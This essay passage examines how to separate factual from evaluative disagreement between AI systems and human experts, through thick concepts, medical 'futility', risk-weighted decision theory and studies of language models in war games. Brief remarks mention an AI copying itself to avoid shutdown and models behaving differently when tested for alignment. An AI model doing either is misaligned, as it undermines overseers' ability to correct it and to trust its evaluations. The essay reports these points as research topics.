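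In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the distinction between facts and values. He thought that thick concepts describe and evaluate at once, and that nobody can separate the two. If he was right, an analyst who sorts disagreements into separate columns for belief and attitude is making a mistake.

### Evaluations that decide where a word applies

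Roberts shows that the argument works only against the simple analysis of "tactful", in which the description alone determines which acts the word covers. A separabilist can abandon that analysis and let the evaluation help determine where the word applies.

On Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's analysis of "distributively just", a distribution of goods is just if it is good and there are some properties, which the meaning of the word does not specify, that make any distribution that has them good. An outsider who learns that the word applies only to distributions still cannot tell which ones it covers without knowing which properties the community thinks make a distribution good. So step 3 of McDowell's argument holds, yet the word still divides into a description (it concerns how goods are distributed) and a thin evaluation.

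They analyse "courageous" in a similar way but find a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than that harm. An AI and a panel might therefore agree on everything a firefighter did and how dangerous it was, but disagree about whether it was courageous because they disagree about the worth of the paintings she saved.

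The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives evaluation an even larger role. He considers the word "fat" said with a sneer. People who sneer at fat people might not apply the sneering word to the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, however large he was, because they admired him too much. Their attitude therefore helps determine whom the word covers, though it is clearly additional to the description "fat". Roberts points out that such an analysis escapes McDowell's argument only if no finite list of rules could capture the exceptions, since the outsider could simply learn such a list.

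These replies preserve separability, but they leave the analyst without a descriptive test for "tactful" or "futile" that could be written in advance and sort every future case. The analyst can still take one case at a time and ask each side which facts led it to use the word and why those facts count.

A description may also be hard to find for reasons unrelated to values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* compares "cruel" with "painful". How painful an experience is depends on its intensity and duration, which people combine differently in different conversations. There may be no way to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain. Yet few people would conclude that "painful" is an evaluation that cannot be separated from the facts.

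Blomberg concludes that McDowell's argument is weaker than its frequent use by philosophers suggests, because it relies on a disputable intuition about what the outsider could learn. But he puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare had to claim that every thick term has a descriptive equivalent, while McDowell needed only one counterexample.

### Whether the evaluation is part of the meaning

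Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford entry and its supplement, replies more radically that thick terms convey evaluations without having them as part of their meaning. Someone who calls a show lewd is mainly saying what kind of show it was. The speaker takes for granted that such shows are bad, and listeners pick this up because most people who use the word think so.

His evidence comes from people who reject the evaluation. Those who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" and asking "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were simply part of what the word asserts, the denial and the question shouldn't convey it, but they do. Speakers can also set the evaluation aside. For example, someone who enjoyed a carnival might say that it wasn't lewd enough and that they hope for better next year.

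Defenders of the usual view, that the evaluation is part of a term's meaning, can explain some of this. Brent Kyle suggests that people who see nothing good in sexual restraint have concluded that nothing is chaste, so even asking whether Isolde is chaste would imply that she might be, which they reject. It also sounds contradictory to call an act cruel but deny that its cruelty made it bad in any way.

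If Väyrynen is right, an analyst can still separate empirical premises from value premises when an argument uses thick terms. The analyst can treat "the operation would be cruel" as an empirical premise and "cruelty is bad" as an unstated value premise.

*Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) reports an experiment on whether people treat the evaluation in a word like "rude" as a mere hint. Speakers can take back a hint without contradicting themselves. Someone who says they ate some of the cookies can add that they don't mean they left any. But nobody can call a thing a couch and then deny having said it is furniture. If evaluations worked like hints, a speaker could call Amy's behaviour rude and add that this was not a criticism.

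Of the 868 participants, 779 passed a short training test. Each read several sentences of one kind, in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back, and rated how far the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The speaker applied thick terms such as "rude", "cruel", "honest" and "courageous" to either someone's behaviour or their character.

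| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Something the words entail (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour (rude) | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour (friendly) | 5.98 |
| A hint in most contexts ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
| A hint in one context (good value, so let's buy it) | 2.70 |

Thick terms as a group scored 0.6 to 0.7 points below entailments and at least 3.6 points above hints. Criticism was about as hard to take back as the claim that a couch is furniture, while praise was noticeably easier to take back, a pattern no theory had predicted. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) had already reported this pattern with 205 participants. In that study, negative terms and entailments both averaged 7.17, positive terms 5.81 and hints 3.74.

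399 other people judged the positive words to be more strongly positive than the negative words were negative, which counts against the explanation that the negative words were simply stronger. In the 2020 paper, Willemsen and Reuter favoured an explanation based on social norms, in which listeners are less willing to let a speaker take back criticism because it can damage a person's reputation. If that is right, the ratings partly measure what listeners will tolerate and not only what words mean.

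The results are strong evidence against the idea that evaluations are ordinary hints, but weaker evidence against Väyrynen's view. Speakers can convey things outside the literal meaning of their words that are still hard to take back, as when "She no longer smokes" takes for granted that she once did. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that some rival theories of this kind survive their test. They also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, which are Väyrynen's best examples, because many people reject the evaluations behind them. They did not test "futile" either, and doctors may use it more technically than the public uses "rude".

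### What "futile" means in one case

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman with severe lung disease has spent five weeks on a ventilator. She is awake for part of most days and recognises her daughters, but she is too confused to discuss her treatment. An AI system that reviews intensive-care records writes that continued life support is futile, but her clinicians write that it is not.

The analyst asks both sides to stop using "futile" and to say how likely the patient is to be alive in six months if life support continues. The AI says 4% and the clinicians say 10%. Of 100 similar patients in the hospital's records, four were alive after six months. The clinicians had been thinking of patients with milder disease, and they lower their estimate to 4%. That settles a disagreement in belief, but the two sides still disagree about whether treatment is futile.

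The AI calls treatment futile when the chance of survival is below 5%, and the clinicians when it is below 1%. By the formula for decision thresholds, the AI counts stopping treatment for someone who would have survived as 19 times as bad as prolonging it for someone who would not, while the clinicians count it as 99 times as bad. More records of past patients would not make these ratios agree, although the analyst should check what each side expects the extra weeks of treatment to be like.

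Larry Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed in 1990 that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it has not worked in the last 100 cases, a standard they called quantitative futility. A treatment that worked 3% of the time would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 100 failures leave open a success rate of up to about 3%, and adopting the rule means accepting that a chance this small is not worth pursuing. A hospital could reasonably set the threshold at 50 failures or 500.

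Suppose the hospital adopts the rule, and both the AI and the clinicians accept it. The clinicians count four successes in 100 cases and conclude that treatment is not futile. The AI counts none, because all four survivors were still in intensive care after six months. They reach opposite verdicts from the same records and threshold because they disagree about what counts as successful treatment. The question about survival hid this disagreement from the start, because it rested on an unstated assumption about which outcome to count.

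Schneiderman and his colleagues called their second definition of futility "qualitative futility". The encyclopedia article *Medical Futility* reports that they distinguished a treatment's effects from its benefits. A ventilator has an effect if it moves air through the lungs, but they thought medicine should aim to "benefit the patient as a whole". They therefore counted treatment as futile if it merely preserved permanent unconsciousness or could not end the patient's dependence on intensive care.

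Others have proposed definitions that avoid any judgment about which lives are worth prolonging. One counts treatment as futile only if it cannot produce its physical effect. Another counts it as futile only if it is unlikely to achieve the patient's own goals. Suppose the woman had often said before she fell ill that she wanted to live to see her first grandchild, who is due in two weeks, and that she will probably live that long on the ventilator. Whether the ventilator is futile then depends on the definition.

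| Treatment is futile if it | Relevant fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| cannot produce its physical effect | The ventilator moves air | Not futile |
| has not kept any of the last 100 patients alive for six months | Four were alive | Not futile |
| has not got any of the last 100 patients out of intensive care | None had left | Futile |
| cannot end dependence on intensive care | She will almost certainly stay there | Futile |
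| is unlikely to achieve the patient's own goal | She will probably live to see the grandchild | Not futile |

All of these definitions involve value judgments. Using the physical definition, which its defenders have called value-neutral, means judging that moving air is a goal worth pursuing for someone who will never wake up. The definition in terms of the patient's goals still requires doctors to judge which goals count, although it seems to let patients decide. For example, doctors rightly refuse to prescribe anabolic steroids to a patient whose goal is to win a bodybuilding contest.

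Official guidance has not removed the ambiguity. Chwang reports that Brody and Halevy compared definitions from medical associations, government commissions and others, and found that many fell between two types of futility. Clinicians often put the evaluation into the definition. When Jox, Schaider and colleagues interviewed 18 physicians and 11 nurses at a German hospital, the interviewees associated futility with failing to achieve goals of care that offer the patient a benefit. An analyst who replaced "futile" with that phrase would still have to ask what counts as a benefit.

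Part of that question is empirical. The analyst can ask the AI and the clinicians how much pain the woman is in, how long she is awake and what she used to say about dying in hospital. Suppose they agree on all of this. The clinicians still think that some months with her daughters in the afternoons would be good for her, and the AI still thinks those months would not be worth the discomfort of the treatment. Their remaining disagreement is in attitude, and they can state it only in thin terms such as "good" and "worth".

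Replacing the word "futile" therefore lets the analyst say where the two sides differ. This does not refute McDowell, because if the analyst had stopped at the survival probability, the most obvious description of what the word means, the remaining dispute would have seemed to make no sense.

### Disagreeing about how to use a word

The AI and the clinicians could end the confusion by writing "futile-1" and "futile-2" for the two senses of "futile". On Chalmers's test for merely verbal disputes, this would show that part of their dispute was about a word. But once a hospital accepts the label "futile", a decision that would have belonged to the patient or her family may pass to the doctors, since according to Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen, doctors ordinarily have no duty to offer a futile treatment.

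Families and hospitals have fought over this in court. Helga Wanglie was on a respirator, and her Minnesota hospital had been unable to wean her off it. Her family was determined to do nothing that would shorten her life. In early 1991, according to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, the hospital asked a court whether medical staff had to provide treatment they considered unbeneficial and inappropriate. The court ruled for the family.

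Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can use a word in different senses and still disagree. In their example, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be speaking truly by their own standard of spiciness. But each is pressing the other to adopt that standard, which matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people express disagreement about how to use a word by using it in competing ways.

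Thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once, lend themselves to disputes about how a word should be used. Plunkett and Sundell borrow a case from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. They disputed whether "athlete", a term of praise in that setting, should cover animals at all. In 1938 Stevenson described a similar practice, in which people press others to change a word's descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force.

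In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell stress that a genuine disagreement does not prove that the parties mean the same thing by their words. An analyst who is sure that the AI and the clinicians really disagree about the woman's treatment should still check what each means by "futile".

The idea also changes how to record a definitional premise. In the school-closure case, the panel and the AI had misunderstood each other about which children would stay at home, and a sentence of explanation cleared it up. But an explanation won't settle whether a hospital should use the word "futile" for treatment that can only keep a patient alive in intensive care. If that label takes the decision away from families, the choice of definition is a value premise about who should decide.

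Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The futility case supports both claims. The AI and the clinicians could agree on a definition of "futile" for the hospital's forms and still disagree about whether to continue the woman's treatment. Two administrators could argue about the same definition merely because one version is easier to enter into a database. Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this, since they distinguish the immediate topic of a dispute, such as how to use a word, from the values that lead people to care about it.

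An AI may not be taking part in the negotiation at all. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, two parties disagree only if each accepts something, such as a plan for using the word, that conflicts with what the other accepts. The AI may have picked up its sense of "futile" from medical articles and have no tendency to defend it. The hospital can test this by telling the AI that the clinicians use the word only for treatments that cannot produce their physical effect, then asking it to review the case again. If the AI adopts their sense and says the treatment is not futile, but still recommends stopping it, it disagrees with them only about the treatment. If it argues that their definition is too narrow, it behaves like a party to the negotiation, at least for as long as it keeps giving that answer.

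### Whether matching past use means sharing a standard

Suppose the hospital instead trains the AI on its ethics committee's past decisions until the AI calls treatment futile in almost exactly the cases where the committee did. The hospital might be wrong to conclude that the AI has learned the committee's standard, because the past cases may fit several standards. The committee might have called treatment futile when a patient could gain nothing worth its burden, while the AI learned to call it futile when a patient would never leave intensive care. As long as no patient gained anything worthwhile in intensive care, the two standards would give the same answers.

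An AI that has agreed with a hospital committee about which treatments are futile can still be like McDowell's outsider, and apply the word differently in a new kind of case. For example, it might call treatment futile for a patient who will die in intensive care within a week but wants to stay alive until her son's flight lands. Many doctors would make an exception for her. If the committee does too, the hospital will have had no warning of the difference from the AI's record of agreement.

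We have reason to expect language models to be good at learning how thick terms have been used. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* reports two experiments, one on taking back evaluations and one on filling in missing words. How positive or negative a word is, and which words it appears with in large collections of text, reliably predicted how people treated thick terms. A model trained on text has plenty of access to such patterns. But *Thickness is more than affective valence*, which compares thick terms in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive terms that are about as positive or negative, suggests that there is more to learn about thick terms than how positive or negative they are.

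Models also seem to respond to more than evaluative words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models with pairs of descriptions in which one version was morally better. Even when neither the question nor the possible answers contained an evaluative word, the models favoured the better version in a median of 90% of 227 pairs, with individual models ranging from 74% to 99%.

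The same study gives a reason to be cautious about looking inside a model for its standard. It identified attention heads, which are internal components, that contributed to moral judgments. The results held fully only for judgments that the models based on evaluative words, and partly when a model had to choose between two versions. A tester who identified the components behind an AI's use of "futile" therefore could not assume that the same ones govern its treatment recommendations. The study's evidence is also limited because the models included small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, and because clear pairs of better and worse conduct reveal little about contested cases like the woman's.

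To find out whether the AI shares the committee's standard, the hospital would do better to write new cases on which the likely standards give different answers. It could describe a patient who will never leave intensive care but is happy there, and another who could go home but would be in constant pain. If the AI and the committee give the same answers without having seen such cases before, the AI has probably grasped the point of the word. But Williams's observer shows that one can grasp the point without sharing it, so the hospital should also ask the AI for its own recommendation in each case.

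*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes building the point of a value into the AI from the beginning. It calls for "thick models of value", structured representations that include the justifications behind people's values, so that an AI can apply those values in situations nobody foresaw. An AI that represented why the committee refuses some treatments would be more likely to respond well to the patient waiting for her son. But the committee's members would first have to agree on the reasons, and they may not, just as the two economists might vote the same way for different reasons.

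An AI that has learned one reasonable standard can still mislead by presenting it as the only one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes models that settle on a single reading of a contested term and answer as though no other were possible. For instance, a model asked which job candidate is most "qualified" may replace the word with something measurable and confidently name a person. The paper borrows the term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that pass as pure description. Its example is "obesity", which people treat as a neutral medical label although it carries judgments about discipline and worth.

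"Futile" is easy to mistake for a medical finding in the same way. The woman's daughters might not think to question a note saying that her treatment is futile. If the AI wrote instead that none of 100 similar patients had left intensive care within six months, the daughters could reply that leaving was not what mattered most to her.

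## Judgments about strategy

A chess engine and a grandmaster who disagree about whether a move is good almost always disagree in belief. The rules fix the goal, so by a good move both mean one that gives the player a better chance of winning or at least drawing. Both have the same information about the position. They can still disagree because neither can follow every line of play to its end, and the engine follows many more lines than the grandmaster does.

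More calculation can settle a dispute about a chess position. Computers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, assuming best play on both sides. Nobody has a proof for most other positions, but engines beat the best human players so reliably that a grandmaster who disagrees with one usually looks for their own mistake.

A grandmaster and a chess engine can also differ if the question isn't precise. A player who needs a win in the last round to take first prize may prefer a risky move to a sound one that leads to a draw. A grandmaster may also call a move good because a tired opponent is likely to make a mistake after it, while the engine evaluates the move against strong replies. Asking both which move does best against the best replies removes these differences.

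Strategic judgments are about what to do over a long course of events, where outcomes depend on what others do and are seldom checked. Military commanders, governments and research planners make such judgments, and an AI's advice may depart from theirs. Separating beliefs from attitudes is much harder here than in chess.

### How war and policy differ from chess

In an invented case, a neighbouring country's patrol boats are harassing a small state's cargo ships in a disputed strait. A panel of retired officers and diplomats recommends naval escorts. An AI system given the same intelligence reports recommends sending the ships by a longer route while the two governments negotiate.

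The government has told both that its goal is to "protect our shipping", which is too vague to settle which plan is better. The longer route is enough if the goal is for the cargo to arrive, but only the escorts will do if ships should be free to use the strait. Ministers may not know which they meant, because they have never had to decide. They may also change the goal as events unfold. If a patrol boat kills a sailor, for example, they may care more about preventing another death, or about punishing the neighbour, than about the strait.

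The methods for separating probabilities from values assume that each side already knows how much it values each outcome. But a strategic adviser may be helping a government decide what its values should be. The panel and the AI could then disagree about which goal the government should adopt, and an analyst who compared only how they weigh a fixed list of outcomes would miss that disagreement.

The panel also argues that rerouting the ships would damage the state's credibility, meaning other governments' belief that it will carry out its threats. Credibility is useful as a means, because a neighbour that expects resistance may not start a crisis. But people who pursue a means for long enough can come to value it for its own sake. The analyst can test whether the panel does by asking it to suppose that everyone abroad would attribute the longer route to bad weather. If the panel then accepts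 that route, it values credibility as a means, and may disagree with the AI only on the causal question of whether backing down would invite further challenges. If it still wants the escorts, it may value standing firm for its own sake, in which case evidence from past crises would not change its mind.

The neighbour is more likely to fire on an escort in the strait if it expects the escort not to fire back, so each side's estimate of the danger includes a belief about what the neighbour believes. In chess, by contrast, the result of a move against the best replies does not depend on what the opponent expects. Publishing an estimate can also change the danger. If the neighbour learns that the government's own AI considers escorts too dangerous, it may conclude that the government will withdraw them under pressure. The panel might therefore reject the AI's estimate in public and accept it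 in private. An analyst who had only the public statements would then record a disagreement that did not exist.

Events may provide little evidence about whether the AI or the panel was right. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a clash at 20% for each convoy and the panel puts it at 5%. The government sends escorts, and the first convoy passes safely. The panel gave that result a 95% chance and the AI gave it 80%, so the safe passage favours the panel by a ratio of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. It would take 18 safe convoys in a row to favour the panel by 20 to 1, and even then only if the neighbour behaved the same way throughout. Nobody would learn what would have happened on the longer route. The government also lacks a large set of similar past cases, such as the 100 similar patients a hospital can look up.

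### Risk attitude

Two advisers could agree on the goal, the probabilities and the value of every outcome and still recommend different plans. They might differ in risk attitude, which is how much weight a decision-maker gives to worse and better possible outcomes, beyond their probability and value. The philosopher Lara Buchak set out a theory of risk attitudes in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

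Suppose a research institute has to choose between two projects. One is certain to produce a result that both its AI and its panel of scientists value at 40. The other has an even chance of producing a result they value at 100 and otherwise produces nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice and the source of the threshold rule for biopsies, recommends the option with the highest average value, which is the uncertain project at 50.

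Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from the book, treats a gamble as its worst outcome plus a chance of something better. She then replaces the probability *p* of the better outcome with a function of it, *r*(*p*):

*value* = *low* + *r*(*p*) × (*high* − *low*).

The risk function *r* rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the same answer as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance counts as a quarter, and the uncertain project is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. So if the AI uses *p* and the panel uses *p*², the AI recommends the uncertain project and the panel recommends the certain one. The AI would recommend the uncertain project if its chance of success were above 40%, but the panel would do so only if the chance were above about 63%.

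When there are more than two outcomes, the formula adds up the possible improvements one at a time. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a person choosing between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job worth 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which is worth 1, and a 50% chance of moderate success, worth 4. It has a 29% chance of great success, worth 6, and a 1% chance of amazing success, worth 7. The person is therefore sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. The start-up is worth

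1 + *r*(0.8) × 3 + *r*(0.3) × 2 + *r*(0.01) × 1.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*, the start-up is worth 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility narrowly prefers it to the job. A cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values it at 3.10 and keeps the job. A risk-inclined person with *r*(*p*) = √*p* values it at 4.88.

Buchak argues that the risk function "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims". On her account, it is neither a belief, such as an estimate of how likely things are to go badly, nor a desire, such as a wish for less risk. Stevenson's notion of attitude is broad enough to cover the difference between the AI and the panel, because they prefer different projects and the institute can follow only one of them. But an analyst who compared only how likely and how valuable they thought each result was would find no difference.

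### Whether expected utility can explain caution

A defender of expected utility theory can say that cautious people value gains less as they accumulate. Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory explains both choices in the way that fits Alice, by treating the second $50 as worth less than the first.

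That description has strange consequences for Bob. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person would turn down a 50-50 chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, expected utility theory implies they would also turn down a 50-50 chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Many people might refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second no matter how much they could win.

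The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that poses a more direct problem. The table gives the value of each option if $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and nothing is worth 0.

| Option | Expected utility | Buchak's formula, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.990 |
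| $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's formula can produce both preferences, but expected utility cannot, whatever values someone gives the three sums. If $0 has a value of 0, the first preference requires 10% of the value of $5 million to exceed 11% of the value of $1 million, and the second requires the opposite.

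However, Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way to attempt this is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after passing up a certain 40 might be worse for the panel than just getting nothing. If the panel values that outcome at −50, the uncertain project averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, the same figure that Buchak's formula gave. Buchak rejects this approach and argues in a section of her book that her theory is more than expected utility with complicated outcomes.

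The dispute affects how the institute should describe the disagreement. If the panel fears the regret of losing a gamble, it values one outcome differently from the AI, and the institute can ask the panel about that directly. If the panel feels no such regret and still wants a guaranteed result, Buchak's description fits it better. On either account, the panel and the AI would agree if better evidence moved the uncertain project's chance of success below 40% or above the point where the panel would switch. That point is 60% if the panel values gambling and losing at −50, and about 63% if it follows Buchak's formula.

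Others might reply that the panel's caution is a mistake, which is most plausible when similar choices recur. If the institute faced 100 independent pairs of projects like this one, choosing the uncertain project every time would yield 5,000 on average, compared with a certain 4,000, and would fall below 4,000 only about 2% of the time. This is the better option even under the panel's risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*², if the panel considers all 100 choices together, since the whole series is then worth about 4,700. An AI that advises many institutes might treat its advice as a policy, while a panel that meets once treats the choice as unique. They could then disagree about one project even if they had the same risk function. This reasoning does not apply to a government in a naval crisis, which cannot count on many similar crises to average out a bad result.

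Critics also say that people who follow Buchak's rule can end up accepting a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Buchak argues that this argument fails, and so do the other arguments that only maximizing expected utility is rational. She answers two critiques in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Philosophers are still developing the theory, as in Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026).

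Buchak proved that, if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, their choices determine their probabilities, their risk function and, up to a choice of scale, their values. Working these out takes many choices, because an adviser who ignored risk but valued the certain result at 63 would make the same choice as the panel between these two projects at any chance of success. The choices must also reflect what the adviser wants. If the adviser may plan badly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and any goal could explain the same behaviour.

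### Language models in games with conflicting aims

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate a model's preferences and its planning failures together. Three mid-sized models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games lasting one to five rounds. In the public goods game, each of two players receives 10 tokens a round and can put some into a common fund. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. The other games involve contributing enough to avert a possible loss and sharing a resource that can collapse. The players' choices also affect the environment.

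The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome, apart from a scaling factor, at

*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*,

where *X* is the model's own money, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. A model might contribute little because it has a low *a*, or because it does not look beyond the current round. So the researchers also estimated how often each model planned only one round ahead, how much it discounted later rounds, and how often it repeated its last move or chose at random.

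The researchers compared these estimates with the models' answers to 15 simpler choice tasks, in which nobody else's decisions affect the result. In the simpler tasks, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it close to none. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

Poor planning across rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. False expectations about the partner are also an unlikely explanation, since the prompt disclosed the partner's fixed rule. A difference in attitude between the two settings is therefore a serious possibility, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their formula may omit something that influences the models' choices, and they described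 each game in only one way, so the wording may have contributed.

Self-interest can also easily be mistaken for concern for others in these games. In the shared-resource game, heavy use by either player lowers the return to both. A model that cares only about its own money may therefore take less, which also helps its partner and the environment.

The researchers then told the models what to value. Models told to care only about their own money gave their partner's money an average weight of 0.05 in the games, and models told to care only about their partner's gave it 0.93. The models followed finer instructions less closely. When the intended weight on money was a third, the estimated weight averaged 0.47, and when it was a half, the estimate averaged 0.48. A model told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the game about averting a loss but 0.42 in the game with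 a shared resource. So if the government in the strait told its AI to value sailors' lives somewhat more than trade, the AI might weigh them differently from one crisis to the next. Abels and colleagues did not test human experts, so their results can help explain only the AI's side of a divergence.

### War games with national-security experts

In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then planned what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers designed the scenario so that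 no action was clearly best.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ statistically significantly from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This count treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches but was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. All three models favoured "hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

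The differences in the actions chosen do not establish that the models and the experts had different attitudes to war. The briefing gave everyone the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. But it did not specify how much extra danger to sailors would be worth a given reduction in the chance of war. The published comparison covers actions but not each group's estimate of how China would respond. Adding the priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing made it fire at Chinese vessels more often, which could have been either because it put sailors' lives first or because it thought that firing would protect them.

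The models were also simulating a team of human players, so their choices were in effect predictions of what experts would do. A prediction can be wrong without revealing anything about the predictor's own attitudes. The models simulated the players poorly. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. Having the models write out a longer discussion made their choices more aggressive. The study therefore shows that the models behaved differently from the experts, but it is better evidence that they misjudged how people act than that they valued peace less.

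Newer studies follow models over a longer crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations based on real crises. The models' choices were close to people's in the base rounds but diverged over time. Their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about an adversary. The models may have valued cooperation more than the people did, or they may have failed to plan for an opponent who would exploit it. The explanations are not enough to tell which, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. The gap may have grown because models and people learned different things from the opponent's moves, or because small early differences put them in different situations later.

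*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) argues that studies built on single decisions miss reputation, credibility and learning. In its simulated nuclear crises, frontier models' styles of play closely resembled those of earlier models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. A style that carries over from a simple game to a nuclear crisis probably does not come from beliefs about either one. It could reflect a habit of planning or an attitude such as a taste for risk.

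A test may also change the attitudes it measures, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. If a government examined its AI's attitudes to war in an obvious safety test, it could not assume that the AI would show the same attitudes in a crisis.

### Experts who disagreed about AI risk

Human experts can explain themselves at length, which should make their strategic disagreements easier to trace. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group were all specialists, while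 nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast and argued with one another. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

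The participants seemed to understand each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so most of the disagreement did not depend on anything they expected to learn soon.

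The two groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

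Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These are differences in belief, or in standards for forming beliefs, and they fit Koçak and colleagues' finding that arguments about existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts.

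However, the study cannot show that values matter less, because the researchers chose the participants for their differing probabilities and then asked them mainly for more probabilities. They also leave open how much hard-to-articulate worldviews, or factors unrelated to the evidence, shape these beliefs. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

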